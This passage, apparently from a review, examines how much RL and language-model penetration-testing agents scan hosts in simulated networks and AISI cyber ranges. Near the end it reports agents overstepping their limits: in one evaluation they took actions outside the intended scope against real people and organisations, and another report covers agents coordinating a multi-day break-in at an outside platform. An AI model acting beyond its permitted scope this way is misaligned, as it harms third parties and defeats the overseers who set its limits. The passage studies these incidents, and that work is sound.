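The better policy also depends on the relative costs of exploits and scans. With four possible exploits, scanning first costs less only if an exploit costs more than one and a third times as much as a scan. At NASim's default cost of 1 for each, trying exploits in turn costs 2.5 on average and scanning first costs 3, so brute force is better. In StochNASim, an exploit costs three times as much as a scan, which makes scanning first the better policy, but not every agent learned it. In NASimJax, Simon and colleagues use masking to rule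 out brute force directly.

None of this shows how much the agents probed machines they did not need, because Simon, Libin and Mees counted actions by type, not by host. The calculation does suggest that the agent with the record had few actions to spare for other hosts. Scanning and capturing the three necessary hosts takes about 16 actions, plus at least one subnet scan, and the agent's attacks took 15 to 20. The necessary path may be longer on networks with eight hosts, which would leave even fewer actions to spare.

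### Learning four networks by heart

An agent can also do without scans if it has already learned what they would reveal. Janisch and colleagues had criticised the common practice of training and testing agents on the same network, and Simon, Libin and Mees measured how misleading this can be. They generated four networks, one of each size from five to eight hosts, and trained agents with the accumulated record on only those four. They trained other agents of the same design on StochNASim's constantly changing networks. Each group had five training runs of a million steps.

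The agents trained on four fixed networks levelled off after about 250,000 steps and scored 195 on those networks, but failed badly on 100 new ones. The agents trained on changing networks needed the full million steps, but scored 167 on both training and test networks.

Scanning the same host in a fixed network always gives the same result. Once the agent recognises which of the four networks it is in, it can predict the result of any further scan, so scanning has no value. The agent can learn a sequence of moves for each network instead of a method for working out what a host runs. Simon, Libin and Mees did not report how often these agents scanned, so it is unclear whether they stopped or continued.

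The 28-point gap between 195 and 167 roughly measures how much an agent loses to scans, failed attacks and wasted moves because it doesn't know the network. Scans probably account for less than half of that, since an agent that scans three hosts for operating system, services and processes loses 9 points. The four fixed networks may also have been easier than average.

### EPPTA: learning what to believe

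The accumulated record is a hand-written rule. *EPPTA* (Li, Zhang and Yang, 2023) tries to have the agent learn something closer to a belief state. It gives PPO a "belief module", a set of neural networks that estimates the current state of the whole computer network. Following the two halves of Bayes' rule for a POMDP, the module first predicts how the agent's action will change the state, then corrects the prediction with the new observation. An LSTM carries information from one step to the next.

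Instead of a probability for every possible network, EPPTA keeps one estimate for each property of each host. Training pushes these estimates, b, towards the observations, o, through an extra penalty with two parts:

- For entries where oₜ is not zero, the penalty is the average of (bₜ − oₜ)². The estimate should match what the agent has just seen.
- For entries where oₜ is zero, the penalty is the average of (bₜ − bₜ₋₁)². The estimate should stay as it was.

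The training loss is PPO's usual loss plus α times this penalty, where the designer chooses the weight α. The penalty's aim is similar to that of the accumulated record, which also adds new information and keeps the rest.

Like the record, the penalty doesn't account for scans that rule out a service. If the simulator reports such a result as a zero, the second part of the penalty pushes the agent to keep its old estimate, whereas Bayes' rule would reduce it to zero. The agent could still learn to treat the result correctly, despite the penalty, if doing so earned more reward.

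Li and colleagues tested EPPTA on six standard NASim networks and compared it with several other methods, including recurrent PPO, which has memory but no belief module. An "oracle" that knows the best plan and whose actions never fail gives the shortest possible attack.

| Network | EPPTA | Recurrent PPO | Plain PPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hosts | 8.4 actions | 8.4 | 12.9 | 8 |
| 23 hosts | 11.4 | 14.8 | 84.9 | 8 |
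| 95 hosts | 15.6 | 20.1 | 413.5 | 12 |

The belief module made no difference on the small network but saved several actions on the larger ones. Having some kind of memory mattered much more than having the belief module.

The agents also needed little scanning in the small network. Li and colleagues list the oracle's eight actions by number. In NASim's numbering, these are two subnet scans, four exploits and two escalations, with no software scans. If the exploits work 90% of the time and everything else always works, this plan takes 4 + 4 ÷ 0.9 = 8.4 actions on average. EPPTA and recurrent PPO both took 8.4, which is too few to include software scans. The network is the same in every episode, so they had almost certainly learned what its hosts run. This may be why LSTM-based memory did so well here and so badly in StochNASim, where an agent has to find out what each host runs in every episode.

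On the 95-host network, EPPTA's 15.6 actions also limited off-path probing. Each action targets one host, so the agent acted directly on at most about 16 of the 95, although its subnet scans would have reached others. An agent that has memorized a network has no reason to explore it, so this is not evidence that EPPTA would be as selective on an unfamiliar network.

Li and colleagues also isolated hosts at random on the 23-host network, as a defender might after noticing a break-in, so that the agent could get no information about them. Raising the isolation probability to 70% lengthened recurrent PPO's attacks from 14.8 to 26.5 actions, and EPPTA's from 11.4 to 14.9. The belief module seems to help an agent continue its attack when it cannot verify its information about hosts.

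The accumulated record could become outdated if a defender changed the hosts themselves. Each entry keeps its highest value, so a service that has disappeared stays in the record for the rest of the episode. An agent that trusted the record would never see a reason to scan again, however fast the network was changing. Simon, Libin and Mees say that records designed by hand may fail in changing networks and suggest that learned memory could eventually do better, although it did worse in their tests.

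The two approaches can also work together. In NASimJax, Simon and colleagues added an LSTM to an agent that already had the accumulated record, and the agent captured all the targets more often in almost every setting. One possible reason is that hosts in NASimJax may have no vulnerable software. Scanning such a host adds nothing to the record, so only an agent with further memory can tell that it has already scanned the host. The main exception was training on randomly generated, densely connected networks of 26 hosts, where the LSTM lowered the average solve rate from about 29% to 19%.

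## Language-model agents in simulated networks: scanning without a designed reward

The agents in StochNASim had to learn from a reward whether scanning was worthwhile. An agent built on a large language model is usually not trained on the test network. It receives a goal in words and uses general knowledge of security work to decide which commands to run. Researchers may score the attack afterwards, but no discovery bonus or scan penalty has shaped the agent's behaviour on that network. How much it scans depends on its existing tendencies, its instructions and its tools.

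Language-model agents usually scan first. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) says language models have broad security knowledge, which presumably includes the textbook order of an attack. Designers often build the same order into the software around the model. According to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), most systems that carry out a whole penetration test make reconnaissance the first phase. Agents in such systems scan first because a fixed procedure requires it, as was the case with Core Security's original planner.

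Instructions can also make breadth an explicit goal. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026), a replication report on a study by Happe and Cito, prints a prompt that tells the agent to collect as many user accounts as it can and to gain access to the computers in a range of 256 addresses. Under that goal, nearly every computer in the range is on the target path. The wording works much like the fixed reward per machine that Sarraute and colleagues proposed in 2011, but it assigns no numerical value to a captured machine or a scan, so the agent has no values from which to calculate whether to continue.

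### Forty emulated networks

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested language-model agents on 40 networks of virtual machines, with 22 to 50 hosts each. They designed ten by hand, including a copy of the network breached at the credit agency Equifax in 2017. A program generated the other 30, with two to four subnets of 7 to 15 hosts, and chose 30% of the hosts outside the public-facing subnet as targets. The agent faces no defender and, depending on the network, has to copy data from the targets or take full control of them.

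The prompt gives the agent a goal and a few facts. In Singer and colleagues' example, the goal is to steal data from a network, and the facts include the network's range of external addresses. The example doesn't specify which hosts hold the data or how many there are, so the agent knows about as little about its targets as an agent in NASimEmu.

The main experiment compares two systems, both using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In ExpertPromptShell, the model writes ordinary shell commands, guided by a prompt the researchers drafted with a security expert. In Incalmo, the model chooses among five high-level tasks: scan, move to another host, escalate privileges, search a host for information, and copy data out. Conventional software carries out each task. Each system had five attempts per network, with a 75-minute limit.

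| Result | Incalmo | ExpertPromptShell |
|---|---|---|
| Networks where at least one attempt reached a target | 37 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Networks where every attempt reached a target | 28 | 0 |
| Networks where the five attempts together reached at least half the targets | 21 | 0 |
| Networks where the five attempts together reached all targets | 9 | 0 |

The last two rows pool the attempts, so five attempts that each reached a different two of ten targets would count as full coverage of the network. The table therefore shows which system is better at attacking, but not how much of a network an agent covers in one attack.

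### Irrelevant commands and irrelevant hosts

Singer and colleagues also read the logs of ExpertPromptShell on the two networks where it did best. Depending on the model and the network, between 47% and 90% of its commands were irrelevant. The agents guessed passwords, looked for misconfigured files and attacked services that had no usable weakness.

For this figure, Singer and colleagues wrote a reference solution for each network and compared each command's name, and the host it ran on, with the commands in that solution. They did not compare the host a scan was aimed at, which is a separate parameter. The test would therefore not mark a scan as irrelevant if an agent scanned a useless host with the right tool from the right machine, so the figure does not measure off-path probing.

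The two networks also have almost no hosts off the attack path, so although the agents clearly wasted a lot of effort, they could hardly have wasted it on hosts they didn't need. In the Equifax copy, 48 of the 50 hosts are databases that the agent is supposed to steal data from, and the other two are web servers, one of which holds the passwords for the databases. In the other network, all 25 hosts hold target data.

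Singer and colleagues do not report how many hosts any agent scanned, but they describe one attempt by another system, CAI, in enough detail to separate reconnaissance from attack. CAI ran nine commands to find the external web servers, tried three unrelated exploits and gave up. Three quarters of its commands were reconnaissance, but it never looked for a weakness in the servers it found.

Incalmo's attack on the Equifax copy was far more orderly. The agent scanned the external network, found both web servers and captured one that held no passwords. It then captured the other, found the passwords and reached all 48 databases. The agent had no way of knowing that the first server was off the target path, because the researchers had put the passwords on one of the two at random. Any agent would pick the wrong server first about half the time.

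On a network with 15 public web servers, an agent using the smaller model Haiku 3.5 captured all of them twice, which added 35 minutes to the attack. The second round was unnecessary, because each server held the password to a different database and capturing each one once was enough to reach them all.

### Stopping early and scanning too little

Incalmo's agents sometimes explored less than they should have. The model can end an attack before time runs out, as an agent in NASimEmu can with its terminate action. In some attempts, the model stopped after capturing a single target. In many, it did not query Incalmo's software for other routes to explore, though it could have. Singer and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of this kind of planning in training.

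The wording of the goal may also matter. An instruction to steal data from a network does not specify how much, so an agent that stops after one database has followed it and counts as a success in the first row of the table. A numerical reward for each target would have given the agent a reason to continue.

On three networks, Incalmo never reached a target. Singer and colleagues traced these failures to reconnaissance. The agent needed one scan from outside the network to find vulnerable web servers and another from inside to find a vulnerable database server. The models didn't seem to understand that a scan can give different results when run from a different place. An agent with that misconception would undervalue the second scan as a repeat of the first. In NASim, an agent could correct the mistake over many training episodes, because an inside scan often leads to a reward, but Incalmo's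 models had no such training.

### One decision, many hosts

Incalmo's model can combine tasks in short programs. Singer and colleagues give the example of one that looks up every external network and scans each in turn. In practice, the models also wrote programs that captured several hosts at once or copied out all the data on a network.

One of the generated networks has four subnets and 41 hosts, 7 of which are targets. In NASim, an agent would need 41 actions to scan every host in this network for services, and it would incur the penalty each time. In Incalmo, an agent with access to all four subnets can scan every host with one program. That includes 34 hosts that are not targets, although the agent may need to go through some of them to reach one.

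This changes when a scan is worthwhile. In the earlier example with an exploit that costs 10 and earns 100, a perfect scan that costs 1 is worth running on a host that has more than a 1 in 90 chance of being vulnerable. If a scan at the same cost covers 40 such hosts, the threshold falls to 1 in 3,600. Scanning selectively may even take more work than scanning everything, because the agent has to specify which hosts to leave out. The load on the network does not fall in the same way, because a sweep still sends traffic to every machine.

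Counting actions is also a misleading way to measure reconnaissance when agents have high-level tools. Suppose an agent scans twenty hosts one at a time and then launches five attacks. Scans make up 80% of its actions. If a tool scans all twenty hosts at once, scans make up only one action in six (17%), even though the agent has scanned the same hosts. A comparison between agents with different tools therefore has to count the hosts scanned.

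A broad search can hinder a language model even when it carries no penalty. ExpertPromptShell adds the output of every command to the text that the model reads before its next decision. In one attempt of 108 commands, this text grew to about 158,000 characters, and a single command that listed file paths produced about a fifth of it. Singer and colleagues think such long records make it hard for the model to keep to a plan. Incalmo stores results in a database that the model can query, so a broad scan does not crowd out other information. This database serves roughly the same purpose as the accumulated record in StochNASim.

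The tools made a large difference to success. When Singer and colleagues replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 narrower ones, no model succeeded on any of ten test networks. When they kept the tasks but removed access to the database and to a service that suggests attack routes, each model succeeded on one to five fewer networks. They didn't measure how either change affected the number of hosts scanned, so the effect of high-level tools on how many hosts a model scans is only inferred from how the tools work.

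### The AI Security Institute's ranges

More recent models need less help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks with real software. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a range called The Last Ones, which has about 20 hosts in four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alerts.

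The main measure is how many of the 32 steps an agent completes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that focuses on industrial equipment.

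| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |

These posts don't give scan counts or quote the agents' instructions about targets or scope. All 32 steps lie on the route AISI designed, so two agents that made the same progress would get the same score, even if one scanned all 20 hosts and the other scanned only the necessary ones.

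The number of tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) is a rough measure of effort, but it doesn't separate reading scan results from planning an exploit. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, then stalled after step 11.

Each attack had a limit of 100 million tokens. The budget was fixed, as in Hoffmann's proposal, and alerts carried no penalty, so the agents had little reason to limit their scanning unless the budget was tight. AISI found that the models were still making progress as they approached the limit, so the limit did constrain them in practice. A scan that wasted many tokens could have reduced the number of steps an agent completed.

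### A range with no planned route

In December 2026, AISI published results for a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the target. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as a small company network with three separately administered parts, for corporate, management and research systems. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no account on it. Its instructions state only its objective, which is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part.

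According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its median run took 15.4 hours, much longer than the headline suggests, and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

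The agents knew what their target was, so they had no reason to search the whole network for others, but they lacked a way in. According to AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built or repaired their own tools. This suggests they did a lot of reconnaissance on how particular services worked, which need not involve many hosts. Running times and costs can't confirm this, because an agent could spend fifteen hours on three machines or on all of them.

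Measuring off-path probing is also harder here than on Singer and colleagues' networks, which have a reference solution. Without one, researchers would have to work out the target path afterwards, perhaps from the successful attack that touched the fewest hosts.

A configuration error let the agents reach protected internal systems without first capturing the outer hosts, a step AISI had meant to require. The agents may therefore have had less reason to explore the outer network than AISI intended.

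### Scope stated in words

In NASim, an agent can act only on the hosts in its list of actions, so it cannot leave the network. A language-model agent may be able to reach other systems, with only an instruction in its prompt to keep it away. The prompt in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* specifies the permitted address range and prohibits the agent from using one of its two network connections. Such an instruction does not make the forbidden action harder, and the agent loses no reward by ignoring it, so it works only to the extent that the model follows instructions.

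The prompt may also omit the limits. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a July 2026 evaluation in which seven models made 122 runs on two cyber ranges. The agents had open internet access to download tools, but AISI had not told them to use it only for that. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the intended scope, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

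Nine runs out of 43 is about one in five, but this is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do the same elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents reused what it had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended scope. The mistake only partly explains the behaviour, since AISI saw similar behaviour in runs with correct instructions.

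AISI concludes that the agents did all this to complete their task. The incident shows that an agent with a narrow goal can act far outside the network when the direct route to that goal is difficult. It is no evidence that these models map networks more widely than they need to, because the most serious actions were not scans.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) examines how OpenAI agents coordinated a break-in lasting several days at Hugging Face, an outside platform rather than a simulated network.

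AISI has since started building finer network controls into its ranges, along with monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. With these controls, the range itself will enforce part of the scope, as NASim does with its fixed list of actions.
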